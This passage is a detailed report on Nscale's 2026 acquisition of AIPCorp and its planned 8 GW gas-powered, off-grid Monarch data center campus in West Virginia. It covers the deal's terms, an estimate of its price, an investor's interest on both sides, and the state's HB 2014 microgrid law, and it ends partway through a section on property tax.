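# Nscale's acquisition of AIPCorp and the Monarch Compute Campus in West Virginia

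## The companies and the site before the sale

On March 16, 2026, the London company Nscale signed an agreement to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp), an American developer that had launched less than seven weeks earlier. AIPCorp's main project was the Monarch Compute Campus, a planned data center site in Mason County, West Virginia, that would generate all its own electricity from natural gas. In *American Intelligence & Power Corporation Signs Agreement to be Acquired by Nscale*, AIPCorp (2026) called the combined business the first "vertically integrated energy-to-compute platform", meaning that one company would own both the power plant and the computers running on it.

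### Power, computing and the wait for the grid

The capacity of power plants and data centers is measured in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, which would cover the average use of roughly 800,000 American homes. Steven Allen Adams reported in *West Virginia officials praise latest changing of hands* that Governor Patrick Morrisey wants to raise the state's electric production from 16 GW to 50 GW by 2050. Monarch's target is 8 GW, which would equal half of the state's current production.

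Gigawatts are used for both generating capacity, the most electricity a plant can produce at one moment, and compute capacity, the size of a computing installation measured by the power it draws. A campus that relies on its own plant needs considerably more generating capacity than compute capacity, because some engines are always down for repair, others must stand ready in case one fails, and cooling uses some of the output. The plan for Monarch's first phase calls for about 2.16 GW of generation, while the letter of intent that Microsoft signed in March covers 1.35 GW of compute. Companies fairly often blur the two in their announcements. AIPCorp wrote of an "8+ GW AI data center project", but the 8 GW is a target for generation, and the computing it could support would be smaller.

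Nscale calls itself a hyperscaler, a company that runs data centers at very large scale, such as Microsoft or Google. The trade press is split. EdgeIR's *Nscale moves into power with AIPCorp deal* calls it a neocloud, a term for newer and usually much smaller cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Data Center Frontier's *Nscale Expands AI Factory Strategy With Power, Platform, and Scale* describes how it increasingly presented itself as an AI hyperscaler over the year before the deal. Neocloud is the better word, given the capacity Nscale was running in March 2026.

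Power is "behind the meter" when a customer generates and uses it on its own site, so that it never passes through the public grid or the utility's meter. A microgrid is a local electricity network with its own generation that can run apart from the public grid. Most microgrids are small, such as those serving a hospital or a military base, and keep a grid connection. Monarch's design is unusual for a microgrid because it is larger and has no grid connection.

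Developers build this way to avoid the wait for a grid connection. When a data center operator applies for grid power, engineers at the utility and the regional grid operator study whether the existing lines, substations and power plants can carry the new load. They can usually carry a shop or a small factory, but an applicant who needs several hundred megawatts usually has to wait while the utility orders transformers, builds lines and sometimes looks for new generation. Many operators are applying at once, so each study also depends on guesses about the other applications. The process can take years, while the data center itself may take only one or two to build. Samantha Cole (2026), in *The Chestnut Grove Caught in the Middle*, also describes data centers as easy to build and much slower to power. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Speed to Power Initiative* presents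 a federal program to help utilities, grid operators and large customers deal with grid constraints in time to meet new demand.

Delay costs an AI company more than it would cost most industrial customers. New generations of chips arrive about once a year, so chips that sit idle without power lose much of their value before they generate any revenue. An operator with its own gas engines can skip the queue for a grid connection, but it must buy the engines, secure the fuel and keep enough spare engines to cover breakdowns without backup from the grid.

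There is also a political argument for staying off the grid, because when a utility builds lines and plants for a data center, some of the cost can end up on household bills. Daniel Shapiro, who ran both Fidelis New Energy (the Houston company that developed the site) and AIPCorp before joining Nscale, made this argument when Luke Hamilton (2026), in *AI data center aims for 2027 launch*, asked about the project's origins. Shapiro said there was a need for large data centers "that did not plug into the grid" and raise people's bills, so the team began designing a microgrid. This seems right about why the design is attractive in 2026, but it leaves out much of the history, since the project began as a hydrogen plant.

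### Nscale up to March 2026

Nscale came out of cryptocurrency mining. Its predecessor, Arkon Energy, was a Melbourne company that set up mining infrastructure where renewable power was cheap and plentiful. Mining and AI computing have different customers and use different chips, but the early work for both involves finding power, getting a site connected, and filling a building with hot machines and keeping them running. Josh Payne, whom EnergyTech's *NScale Acquires 8-GW Monarch Compute Campus Project in West Virginia* describes as an Australian former coal miner, founded Nscale in London in May 2024. Arkon wound down, and Nscale took over a hydropowered data center site at Glomfjord in northern Norway.

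Nscale raised $155 million in its first large round in December 2024 and $1.1 billion in September 2025. It then raised another $433 million that year through an agreement that later converts into shares. On March 9, 2026, a week before the AIPCorp agreement, it announced a $2 billion Series C (a startup's third major round of share sales) that valued the company at $14.6 billion. EdgeIR called it the largest Series C in European history. Three people joined the board at the same time: Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Meta; Susan Decker, formerly of Yahoo; and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister.

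Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company, invested in Nscale's 2025 and 2026 rounds and had been its partner in a Norwegian data center venture. Nvidia, Dell and Nokia also invested. Nvidia supplies Nscale's chips, Dell the server systems built around them, and Nokia the network equipment. Supplier investment is common in AI infrastructure and isn't a sign of anything improper. But a supplier that expects a large order has a reason to invest that an ordinary shareholder lacks, so the $14.6 billion valuation is weaker evidence of what the business was worth than it would be if only outsiders had set the price.

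It was certainly a price for the future. Nscale's audited revenue was $19.1 million in 2024 and $33 million in 2025, according to the registration statement it filed in September 2026, so investors in March were paying more than 440 times the previous year's revenue. They were buying a pipeline of projects, most of them with Microsoft as the customer:

| Site | Size or equipment | Position |
|---|---|---|
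| Glomfjord, Norway | 30 MW | Operating, Nscale's own site |
| Iceland | 15 MW | Operating, inside Verne Global's campus |
| Sines, Portugal, first building | About 12,600 Nvidia chips for Microsoft | Operating in 2026, inside Start Campus's data center |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW | In development |
| Loughton, England | | In development |
| Ward County, Texas | About 104,000 Nvidia chips for Microsoft | In development |

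At around 2 kilowatts per chip, which is typical when the rest of the server is included, the Portuguese building would draw about 25 MW. Adding Glomfjord and Iceland brings the total to about 70 MW. This is a generous count for March 2026 because it includes everything now running in Iceland and Portugal, some of which may not have been running then, as well as space inside other companies' data centers. Even so, the 1.35 GW of compute in the Microsoft letter of intent was nearly twenty times as much.

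Generating electricity was also a departure for Nscale. Data Center Frontier described the purchase of AIPCorp as the clearest sign yet of Nscale's shift toward vertical integration, because it made energy infrastructure central to the business. The people who knew how to develop that infrastructure worked at AIPCorp and Fidelis, and they joined Nscale as part of the deal.

### From hydrogen to gas

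AIPCorp dates Fidelis's work on Monarch to 2021. The first public announcement, on August 16, 2023, described a very different project. The West Virginia Governor's Office's *Gov. Justice announces Fidelis New Energy to build hydrogen project* (2023) focused on the Mountaineer GigaSystem, a plant to make hydrogen from natural gas. The Monarch Cloud Campus, a group of data centers that would run on that hydrogen, came second.

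Such a plant uses an old process in which high-temperature steam breaks up the methane in natural gas, ultimately producing hydrogen and carbon dioxide. Most hydrogen plants release the carbon dioxide. Fidelis proposed to capture it and pump it into porous rock deep underground, and to use renewable energy as well, so that net emissions over the whole chain would be zero. The plan had four phases. Each would make more than 500 metric tons of hydrogen a day and cost about $2 billion, and the first would start up in 2028. With all four running, Fidelis expected to bury about 10 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, and the state expected to collect more than $100 million a year for it, or around $10 a ton. The data centers could eventually reach 1,000 MW, for a further $5 billion or more.

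By a rough calculation, the data centers would have used about two thirds of the hydrogen planned from all four phases of the plant. A metric ton of hydrogen holds about 33 megawatt-hours of heat. If a power plant turned 55% of that into electricity, 1,000 MW of data centers running around the clock would use about 1,300 tons a day. The remaining third would have been shared among the other uses listed in the governor's announcement, which were greenhouses, transportation and steel.

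West Virginia backed the plan with public money and public land. The state Economic Development Authority approved up to $62.5 million in forgivable loans in August 2023, as Adams reported, in two parts:

- $25 million for work before construction. To have this forgiven, Fidelis had to drill its carbon storage wells and have air permits in hand by 2025, and to hold the remaining air permits and a Class VI permit (the federal permit for injecting carbon dioxide for long-term storage) by 2026.
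- $37.5 million for construction and buying property, forgivable once the project met its commitments on jobs and investment.

Adams reports the approval and the terms but no payment, so $62.5 million is the most the state may have lent. The agreement also contained smaller commitments than the governor's office announced, with 125 permanent jobs instead of 800, and $2 billion of investment. The $2 billion matches the amount for a single phase, so the agreement probably covered only the first of the four.

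Fidelis and the state finalized a land deal that gave Fidelis exclusive rights to store carbon dioxide underground in certain areas. The injected gas settles in tiny gaps in the rock, which lawyers call pore space and which an owner can lease like any other property. According to Adams, the pore space lay beneath state forests, wildlife management areas and other state property, and the state would earn royalties on it.

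As a later part of the plan, a Fidelis subsidiary called MGS CNP 1 applied for an air permit to build a boiler that would burn wood and other plant material for electricity and capture the carbon dioxide. Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, so burying it after combustion can in principle reduce the amount in the atmosphere, which would help a gas-based project claim zero emissions overall. WVDEP (2025), the state's environmental regulator, took public comments on the application until October 8, 2025. It then issued the permit over the objections of residents and environmental groups, Mike Tony reported in the *Charleston Gazette-Mail*. According to the application, the power would go to undisclosed operations near a hydrogen plant that another Fidelis affiliate was proposing. Fidelis was therefore still pursuing hydrogen in 2025, at least on paper.

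By January 2026 the public plan no longer included hydrogen. *Monarch Compute Campus*, a profile by the energy project tracker Cleanview, notes that the relaunch presented Monarch as an 8 GW natural gas microgrid and did not mention hydrogen or carbon storage. When Jim Justice, the former governor and by then a US senator, welcomed the launch of AIPCorp, his office wrote that he and Fidelis had announced a "data center and microgrid campus" in 2023, although the 2023 announcement does not use the word "microgrid".

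In the January and March releases, Fidelis gave no reason for the change, so any explanation is partly guesswork, but the most obvious one is money. When the federal government chose a group of Appalachian projects as one of its hydrogen hubs, Fidelis New Energy thanked Senator Joe Manchin for the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes clean hydrogen. Shapiro credited that law with the "legal certainty" that made clean hydrogen projects viable. Projects that depend on a subsidy are at risk if a later Congress changes it, and in July 2025 Congress shortened the period in which new plants could qualify for the hydrogen tax credit.

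Speed probably counted for at least as much. Under the 2023 plan, Fidelis would produce its first hydrogen in 2028, and only after building a chemical plant, drilling storage wells and obtaining a type of permit that few projects had ever received. Burning the gas directly requires none of this and avoids the energy lost in converting gas to hydrogen and then to electricity. Meanwhile, demand from AI companies had grown enough for the data centers to support the whole project, and those customers wanted power in 2027. The project gave up the promise of net-zero emissions that had led the 2023 announcement.

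The old plan has since caused some confusion. EdgeIR wrongly reported that Monarch would supply up to 8 GW of clean, renewable power, and in September 2026 News From The States still reported that the wood-burning plant might power the campus. But according to Jim Ross's *Point Pleasant data center*, the construction application of April 2026 described the first phase as a 2.16 GW off-grid facility running on natural gas. The applicant was Monarch Cloud Campus LLC, which Nscale now owns and which still carries the 2023 name.

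### The launch of AIPCorp

Fidelis and the investment firm 8090 Industries launched AIPCorp as a joint venture in January 2026, according to CommercialSearch's *Nscale to Buy AIPCorp, Take Over 8 GW Megaproject*. Fidelis contributed the site, the work on gas supply, the staff, and a state microgrid designation that West Virginia's 2025 law on private power, HB 2014, built on. Shapiro became AIPCorp's chief executive, and Bengt Jarlsjo, who had worked with Shapiro for more than 20 years, was a co-founder.

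8090's contribution is less clear. The firm partners with more than 20 large industrial companies and invests in areas such as energy, AI and removing carbon from heavy industry, according to *Recent News about 8090 Industries*, a profile in the Spanish startup directory startups.one.gob.es. Cleanview lists it as AIPCorp's founding strategic partner and names a separate firm, LuminArx Capital Management, as a financial backer, but gives no sum for either. Most likely, 8090 brought money and introductions, and it had an interest on both sides of the sale that followed.

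AIPCorp announced its plan on January 28 jointly with the engine maker Caterpillar (2026) and Boyd CAT, the regional Caterpillar dealer. AIPCorp had signed a purchase agreement for 2 GW of gas-fired generator sets, for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027. Batteries would work alongside the engines, because the power draw of an AI data center can swing sharply within seconds. The first power would come online in 2026 and the full 2 GW in 2027. Further phases would bring the site to 8 GW. Marcellus Drilling News' *Huge New Data Center Coming to Mason County, WV* reported an eventual 10 GW, but the companies have mostly cited 8 GW.

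AIPCorp had signed a contract for 2 GW of engines but still had to pay for them, and the loan offered by Caterpillar's finance arm was "subject to customary terms and conditions". The other 6 GW was a target with no equipment ordered. AIPCorp named no customer for any of this capacity. It also had little or no computing business of its own. It described its work as developing, owning and operating power systems for other companies' data centers, and said it was evaluating more sites around the country where it could do the same. This helps explain why it sold so quickly to Nscale, which had customers asking for computing but too little power to serve them.

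Very little existed at the site when the two companies signed in March. Nscale agreed to buy the land position, the state designation, the engine order, the gas arrangements and the team. Site preparation began in April 2026, which Cleanview confirmed from satellite images of land clearing, and the application for a construction permit was filed on April 20.

### The site

Monarch lies north of Point Pleasant, the seat of Mason County, along W.Va. 62 and near the east bank of the Ohio River, across from the state of Ohio. The wood-burning plant that Fidelis proposed would stand off the same road, just north of the county airport. Its turn-off is about three miles from Point Pleasant, according to Mountain Media. The nearest neighbors include the community of Camp Conley. Part of the campus is the former Clements State Tree Nursery. Jeff Jenkins (2026) reported in *Morrisey issues statement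 about tree preservation in Mason County* that the state closed the nursery in May 2021. A little over an acre of American chestnuts still grows there, a species that a blight nearly wiped out in the first half of the twentieth century.

The site's main attraction is gas. Mason County is within reach of the Marcellus and Utica shales, two of the most productive gas formations in the United States, and several pipelines already pass close by. AIPCorp wrote in March that the campus "is powered by" Marcellus gas through multiple pipelines, including the Prosperity Line. But no generators were running yet, and Cleanview describes the Prosperity Line as a pipeline that the utility Hope Gas has announced plans for. It would be 30 miles long and 24 inches across, and it would stay entirely inside West Virginia, so it would not need the federal licensing required for pipelines that cross state borders.

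Cleanview and Marcellus Drilling News both report that the river would supply cooling water. Neither AIPCorp in March nor Caterpillar in January mentioned a rail connection or a fiber-optic route. Rail would make it easier to move heavy equipment, but trucks or barges could do the job. The campus can't serve customers elsewhere without high-capacity data lines, however, so Nscale will have to bring them in if they aren't there already.

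Published accounts disagree about the size of the site. Marcellus Drilling News gave 2,380 acres when AIPCorp launched in January 2026 and repeated the figure in May in *Mason County, WV Data Center* (2026). AIPCorp gave 2,250 acres in March, and Nscale (2026) wrote "up to 2,250 acres". Adams gives both numbers in one article, 2,380 in the reporter's own description and 2,250 in a quotation from the speaker of the state's House of Delegates. Nobody has explained the difference of 130 acres, or about 5%. The simplest explanation is that 2,380 was the launch figure and people kept using it after the companies had revised it. The better figure is 2,250 acres, about 3.5 square miles, because both the buyer and the seller gave it at the time of the sale.

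Either figure is more than double the 1,000 acres that the oil industry journal JPT reported for the hydrogen plant in 2023, although Fidelis was already planning to put some data centers on additional land in the county. The words "up to" in Nscale's version suggest the boundary wasn't final in March. Ross (2026) reported in *Time to sell?* that by June the company was offering to buy the homes of people living next to the campus at Camp Conley, and some were selling.

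## The acquisition agreement and its terms

AIPCorp signed a definitive agreement with Nscale Global Holdings Limited, then the parent company of the Nscale group. A definitive agreement is the full, binding contract for a sale, although ownership passes only later, at closing. It is a much firmer commitment than the letter of intent with Microsoft that Nscale announced the same day. Nscale first issued its release on the evening of March 16, Central European time, though some copies are dated March 17.

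The news had already leaked on March 12, when Anissa Gardizy reported in The Information, a technology news site, that Nscale was in talks to take over the site before an initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public). The next day, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics published *Nscale in talks to acquire 8GW Monarch Compute Campus in West Virginia* (2026), which named Amazon, Meta and the AI cloud company Fluidstack as others reportedly interested in the property.

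### What Nscale bought

Nscale bought a company whose assets were mostly rights, contracts and people. DCD described AIPCorp as the owner of the property, but according to Aker's *Nscale to acquire American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026), AIPCorp "holds rights to acquire" the 2,250 acres. Aker is probably the better source, because it issued its statement as a stock exchange notice under securities law and its chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, sits on Nscale's board. Unless AIPCorp used its rights before the closing, Nscale still had to buy the land after buying the company. Neither Aker nor the two parties disclosed the price of the land or when the rights would expire.

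When the agreement was signed in March, the site had its state microgrid designation, a scarce asset, but still needed permission to build the power plant. The application for a construction permit was not filed until April 20, five weeks later. The Information reported that Nscale had told investors the site had cleared local regulatory hurdles and secured power equipment for the first phases. DCD went further and wrote that the property had cleared the necessary regulatory obstacles, which overstated its progress.

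Nscale acquired the engine order and the gas arrangements along with the company, but it's less clear what happened to what was left of the hydrogen project. Neither side's press release lists the rights to store carbon dioxide under state land or the permit for the wood-burning plant, and Fidelis affiliates may have kept both.

Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, reports that the buyer later reorganized, on May 4 and 5, when Nscale Limited became the new parent of Nscale Global Holdings. Nscale Limited plans to list in New York as Nscale plc. It also split each share into 60, so share counts from March must be multiplied by 60 to compare them with those in the S-1, the registration statement for the IPO.

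### The two press releases

The companies described the same purchase in noticeably different terms.

| Subject | Nscale's wording | AIPCorp's wording | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | "up to 2,250 acres" | 2,250 acres | Rights to acquire |
| Full generating capacity | "up to 8GW+", planned for 2031 | "8+ GW", no date | Target, with engines ordered for 2 GW |
| First phase | 2 GW by the first half of 2028 | No separate figure or date | Plan, with engines on order |
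| Fuel | No reference to gas | "is powered by" Marcellus gas | Supply arrangements, no plant running |
| Legal status | State-certified microgrid | State-certified microgrid | Existing designation |
| Staff | The full AIPCorp and Fidelis organization | 22 people by name | Existing team |

Only the designation and the team existed in the form that the companies described. The figure "up to 8GW+" is vague because "up to" sets a limit and the plus sign removes it. But Nscale gave dates for its plans and used words such as "planned" and "potential", whereas AIPCorp wrote about an 8 GW project in the present tense and relied on a general disclaimer at the end for caution. Aker was the most careful, calling the first 2 GW a target and the expansion to 8 GW an ambition.

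These differences fit the position of each company. AIPCorp's owners were selling and had good reason to describe the deal as complete. Nscale had submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on February 17, according to Rijo, so its lawyers were probably already checking its public statements. Even so, Nscale wrote in the headline of its release that it "acquires" AIPCorp, and made clear only in the text below that it had signed an agreement to do so.

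Neither company pointed out that the date for full power had slipped. In January AIPCorp had promised the first power in 2026 and the full 2 GW in 2027. By March, within seven weeks of the launch and before anyone had cleared the land, Nscale was promising 2 GW by the first half of 2028, as much as six months later. The delay is not long for a project of this size, and Nscale may simply have wanted a date it could defend.

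People disagree about what to call Nscale, and its own release uses two terms. The headline has "full stack AI hyperscaler", but further down Daniel Shapiro calls the combined business an integrated "neocloud platform".

### The Houston division

The purchase gave Nscale a new global division, based in Houston, to develop its power supply. Nscale called it Nscale Energy & Power, with Shapiro as Chief Power Officer and Bengt Jarlsjo as deputy. AIPCorp, in its own release, called it Nscale Global Energy & Power and gave Shapiro's title as Chief Power & Energy Officer. CommercialSearch reported that the division would launch once the parties had finalized the deal, although AIPCorp was already using Shapiro's new title on March 16.

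Of the 22 people on AIPCorp's list, seven would lead the division under Shapiro and Jarlsjo. They cover commercial work, project development, engineering, construction and delivery, finance, and the management of finished plants. Only the Monarch site manager has a title tied to the campus. The team is a normal size for a developer, which finds sites, arranges contracts, and hires other companies to build. But it is small for overseeing a 2 GW power plant, and Nscale also wants it to work on future projects around the world.

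Nscale credited the team with "nearly a decade of experience and continuity in AI infrastructure development", which is hard to reconcile with work at Monarch that began only in 2021. Shapiro and Jarlsjo's long partnership in project development, financing, construction and operations is more relevant to what Nscale needed. The companies didn't disclose how long either had agreed to stay, though this kind of purchase can lose much of its value if the people leave.

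### The advisers

Morgan Stanley was Nscale's financial adviser, and Latham & Watkins was its law firm. Greenhill, an investment bank affiliated with Mizuho, advised AIPCorp, and the law firm Vinson & Elkins represented Fidelis. The companies named no separate counsel for AIPCorp or 8090 Industries.

Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Nscale on Acquisition of American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026) lists 32 lawyers. Besides corporate and tax specialists, the team covered real estate, construction, employee benefits and matters before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity and gas. The list doesn't include the deal's terms, but it suggests where Nscale's lawyers expected complications. A site cut off from the public grid avoids much federal regulation, and a buyer would want to confirm that before buying it.

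Several of these firms went on to work on the IPO. Morgan Stanley became one of its three lead banks, Mizuho joined as one of ten others, and Latham & Watkins represents Nscale. Nscale's main advisers on the purchase could therefore expect further fees from a company that the purchase made larger. Such overlaps are common and don't suggest that anyone gave bad advice.

### The price

Neither release gives a price. Aker disclosed that Nscale would pay in a combination of cash and shares. The exact price, the split between cash and shares, any later payments tied to milestones, and the accounting treatment all remain unconfirmed. The S-1 is the most likely place to find them, because the accounts for the six months to June 30 would cover a purchase in the spring of 2026, and companies normally have to explain a large acquisition in the notes to their accounts.

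The accounting treatment would show whether Nscale classed AIPCorp as a business or a group of assets. For a business, Nscale records what it bought at fair value and anything it paid above that as goodwill, an asset it may later have to write down. For a group of assets, Nscale records no goodwill and spreads the whole cost over the land rights, contracts and other items. AIPCorp had a team but little or no revenue, so either treatment is possible.

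Aker's figures allow a rough estimate of the part that Nscale paid in shares. When a company issues new shares to pay for something, everyone else's percentage falls, and the size of the fall reveals how many shares it issued. In a notice of March 27, Aker (2026) put its stake after the Series C funding round at 23.9% on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares that Nscale may have to issue later as well as those that exist. At the end of March, with the AIPCorp purchase included, the stake was 22.76%. If Aker's own holding stayed the same, the new shares came to:

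23.9 ÷ 22.76 − 1 ≈ 5.0% of the shares that existed before

The Series C valued Nscale at $14.6 billion, and 5.0% of that is about $730 million. A second calculation, based on Aker's forecast that its percentage of the existing share capital would fall from 27.3% to 25.8%, gives about $740 million. A range of $650 million to $800 million is safer because the published percentages are rounded and the $14.6 billion may already include the new shares.

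This estimate depends on Nscale having issued no other shares at the time and on the Series C price being a fair value for its stock, which was not publicly traded. Some of the shares may also be for later milestones or for AIPCorp's staff. The estimate excludes the cash, so the full price was probably higher. Even with these uncertainties, AIPCorp's owners received a large sum for a project without a working power plant. The shares alone were worth roughly 20 times Nscale's 2025 revenue.

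Paying that much is arguably reasonable. The Information puts the cost of setting up 1 GW of Nvidia-powered servers at more than $50 billion, so $730 million would be less than 1.5% of that. If a lack of power is preventing Nscale from serving customers, even an expensive site adds little to the total cost, provided the power arrives on time.

According to The Information, documents that Goldman Sachs prepared for Nscale's fundraising showed the company's projected revenue rising from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $30 billion in 2027, assuming that the AIPCorp purchase went through. Yet the schedule in the March release allowed the first 2 GW to take until the first half of 2028. Nscale has other projects, and part of the campus could start earlier, but the size of the 2027 increase seems to assume AIPCorp's January timetable or an even more optimistic one. An investor who relied on the forecast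 would have overvalued the site.

### Whether the deal closed

The purchase almost certainly closed in the spring of 2026, but the exact date is unconfirmed. The best evidence again comes from Aker, which still described the completion as a future event late on March 27. Aker's *First Quarter Results 2026*, published on May 8, reports that Nscale had settled the purchase in cash and shares, slightly diluting the existing shareholders. Aker also gave its stake in Nscale as 22.76% on March 31 "after its acquisition of AIP".

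On a literal reading, the purchase closed between March 27 and March 31. That would be quick, because most American acquisitions of this size require an antitrust filing and a 30-day wait, and March 31 is only 15 days after March 16. It is still possible, since companies can file before they sign the final contract, regulators can end the wait early, and some purchases are exempt. But Aker may also have calculated its March 31 stake as if a deal that closed in April had already gone through. It is safer to say only that the purchase had closed by May 8.

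A later lobbying registration, filed in July with the Clerk of the House of Representatives (2026), is consistent with this. It lists an Aker subsidiary as the owner of 22.68% of Nscale, which is close to the stake Aker had forecast after the purchase and below the 23.9% it would have held without the deal. The evidence is indirect, since other share issues could have produced a similar number.

### 8090 Industries on both sides

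8090 Industries co-founded AIPCorp and was also an investor in Nscale, which agreed to buy it. Nscale (2026) announced on March 9 that Aker and 8090 had led its $2 billion Series C. One week later, Nscale agreed to acquire AIPCorp, 8090's joint venture with Fidelis. Both March 16 releases identify 8090 as a backer of AIPCorp, but neither mentions that it had just co-led a funding round for Nscale.

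8090 would gain from an overpayment if it owned a larger share of AIPCorp than of Nscale. Suppose it owned half of AIPCorp and 10% of Nscale, and Nscale overpaid by $100 million. 8090 would receive an extra $50 million as a seller and lose about $10 million as a shareholder in the buyer. Neither share appears in the March announcements. Aker put in $350 million of the $2 billion Series C, so 8090 could have bought at most about 11% of Nscale in that round, and in practice less, because nine other named investors took part. It may have held some shares already. AIPCorp was a two-party joint venture, and a co-founder of one would usually own much more than 11%, so 8090 probably stood to gain from a higher price.

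Payment in shares reduces this problem slightly, because 8090 would take part of its proceeds in Nscale stock and lose money if Nscale did badly. But the other shareholders would still bear most of the cost of issuing too many shares.

The funding round and the purchase also seem to have been closely linked. The forecasts in Nscale's fundraising documents assumed that it would buy AIPCorp, and Rayyan Islam, a co-founder of 8090, praised Nscale on March 9 for integrating everything "from energy and data centers to compute". Nscale had done very little in energy by then, so Islam may well have had the coming purchase in mind. The Information also reports that 8090 told prospective Nscale investors that the company could go public by September. 8090 was therefore promoting Nscale's shares around the time it was selling Nscale a company, and the sale made those shares easier to promote.

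None of this is improper if the other shareholders knew about it and people without a stake in AIPCorp approved the price. Companies in this position usually take formal precautions, such as having independent directors negotiate the deal, keeping anyone with a conflict out of the vote, or paying a bank for a written opinion that the price is fair. The March announcements mention none of these. Nscale may have taken some of them without disclosing it, since a private company has no general duty to publish such details.

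There were some informal checks against overpayment. Aker owned about a quarter of Nscale and had disclosed no interest in AIPCorp, so it would have borne about a quarter of any overpayment, and Eriksen sat on the board that would normally approve such a deal. Aker publicly supported the purchase and told its own shareholders to expect "material value creation". Nscale didn't identify any of its seven directors as a representative of 8090. The two sides had separate bankers, and if Amazon and Meta were really interested, AIPCorp could have sought a high price without help from a friendly investor. Aker's position is the most persuasive of these checks because Aker had the most to lose. But Aker was also about to report a large gain on its Nscale stake, which gave it its own reasons to welcome a deal that supported the $14.6 billion valuation.

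The IPO should force more disclosure. US rules require a company selling shares to the public to describe its recent large transactions with directors, executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of its voting shares. If 8090 was above that threshold, Nscale must disclose the purchase of AIPCorp in its S-1, along with the value of 8090's interest in the transaction.

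## The West Virginia law on private power for data centers

With AIPCorp, Nscale acquired a legal position that few American power developers have. In most states, a company that builds a power plant and sells the electricity to other businesses on the same site may be regulated as a utility. A state commission then controls its prices and often decides whether it may build. West Virginia's Power Generation and Consumption Act of 2025 (HB 2014) lifted most of that regulation for approved data center sites. Governor Patrick Morrisey signed the bill on April 30, 2025, in Point Pleasant, the town next to Monarch (Young 2025, *Power Generation Law Will Bring Economic Development, Say Proponents*). It took effect on July 11.

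### What the law allows

Under HB 2014, the state's secretary of commerce decides whether to certify microgrid districts and high-impact data centers. In a microgrid district, a private company may generate power and distribute it to the businesses there. A high-impact data center is a large computing site covered by the law's special tax rules and its limits on local regulation. A campus like Monarch needs both certifications, while a data center that buys its power from a utility needs only the data center certification.

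The State of West Virginia's *West Virginia Certified Microgrid Development Program* lists what a developer must show before the secretary will certify a district:

- The project will have a significant and positive economic impact on the state, and the district is necessary to attract at least two businesses to locate or expand there.
- The land is nearly contiguous and covers no more than 2,250 acres.
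- High-impact data centers will use more than 70% of the electricity.
- No more than 10% will go to the wholesale market (the market where power plants sell to utilities), and the district will use the rest.

A developer that exported the full 10% would have less than 20% left for factories or other businesses.

The developers most likely drew Monarch's boundary to fit the acreage limit, which would explain why the published figures for its size differ. Reports up to January 2026 gave 2,300 or 2,380 acres, both too big for one district, but by March the companies were giving exactly the legal maximum.

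To apply, a developer sends the secretary a letter of intent covering the location, the target customers, the investment and evidence of financial capacity, the timetable, the type of each generating unit, and any backup power the site would need from local utilities. The letter is confidential and exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Developers must normally spend 120 days trying in good faith to buy power from the local utility first. The state waives this requirement for districts of 300 MW or more and for those with no utility connection after construction, and Monarch qualifies on both grounds.

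Once the secretary has certified a district, the Public Service Commission, which regulates West Virginia's utilities, has no authority over the microgrid's rates, conditions of service or customer complaints. The developer also doesn't need the commission's siting certificate or its certificate of convenience and necessity, a finding that the public needs a proposed plant. The exemption from certificates probably helps Monarch the most, because certificate cases take time and give opponents a place to argue against a plant. The exemption from rate regulation matters less, because states regulate rates mainly to protect customers who have no other supplier, and a company the size of Microsoft can protect its interests in a contract. Environmental permits are still required, so Monarch had to apply to the state's environmental regulator for permission to build its engines.

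The West Virginia Legislature gave national security as one reason for the law. In the law's findings, it described the concentration of data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, as a vulnerability that invites cyberattacks and espionage, and presented West Virginia as the best place in the country to put new data centers.

The Department of Commerce filed detailed rules for the law, one emergency and one permanent, on November 10, 2025, and took public comments until December 10, according to The Intelligencer's *Site certification rules released for West Virginia's new data center microgrid law* (2025). West Virginia Watch reported that the Legislature passed the accompanying rules in its 2026 session, and that they would keep nearly all the information developers provide out of public view.

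### The earlier law and Monarch's certification

West Virginia already had a microgrid law, passed in 2022 with a Jackson County site in mind. A Berkshire Hathaway company planned to run a titanium plant there on solar power, and the law let it do so outside normal utility regulation. That program was small and required renewable power. HB 2014 increased the number of microgrids the state would allow, as Young reported, and let them use any fuel.

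In March 2026, AIPCorp called Monarch the first state-certified AI microgrid in the country, "grandfathered under existing law" and allowed by HB 2014 to use all power sources. AIPCorp was apparently claiming that the state had certified the site under the earlier program and that the certification survived the change in the law. The company also needed the permission to use all power sources, because a designation that required renewable power would have been useless for 2 GW of gas engines.

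Fidelis was planning to burn fossil fuels at the site before the law allowed it. In February 2025, two months before the signing, Simms (2025) reported that Fidelis had partnered with the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox to power an AI campus there with coal, natural gas and biomass. AIPCorp later wrote that its sale to Nscale "would not have been possible" without Morrisey and the new law. HB 2014 applies statewide, but Monarch was clearly one of the projects its supporters had in mind.

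The state has documented Monarch's certification as a data center more clearly than its certification as a microgrid. On September 3, 2026, Morrisey announced that the Department of Commerce had certified Monarch as a high-impact data center, as Coyne (2026) reported in *New data center project coming to Mason County, W.Va*. AIPCorp had already referred to a certification in March, so it must have meant an earlier one for the microgrid. The date of that certification is unconfirmed, and the public evidence for it comes mainly from the companies.

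I would be wrong to call this a serious legal risk for Nscale on present evidence.

The department that certified the data center would also decide on the district, and the state has supported the project since 2023. But Monarch's exemption from the Public Service Commission depends on the microgrid certification, so residents have good reason to want to see it. The description "first" also depends heavily on the qualifier "AI", since the earlier program began with a titanium plant.

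### How the state and the county divide the tax

West Virginia taxes business property on 60% of its appraised value. A 2009 state law lets high-technology businesses, including data centers, have their equipment appraised at salvage value, which the state sets at 5% of the original cost, as The Dominion Post (2026) reported. A $1 million server is therefore appraised at $50,000, and its owner pays tax on 60% of that, or $30,000. Land and buildings do not get this discount.

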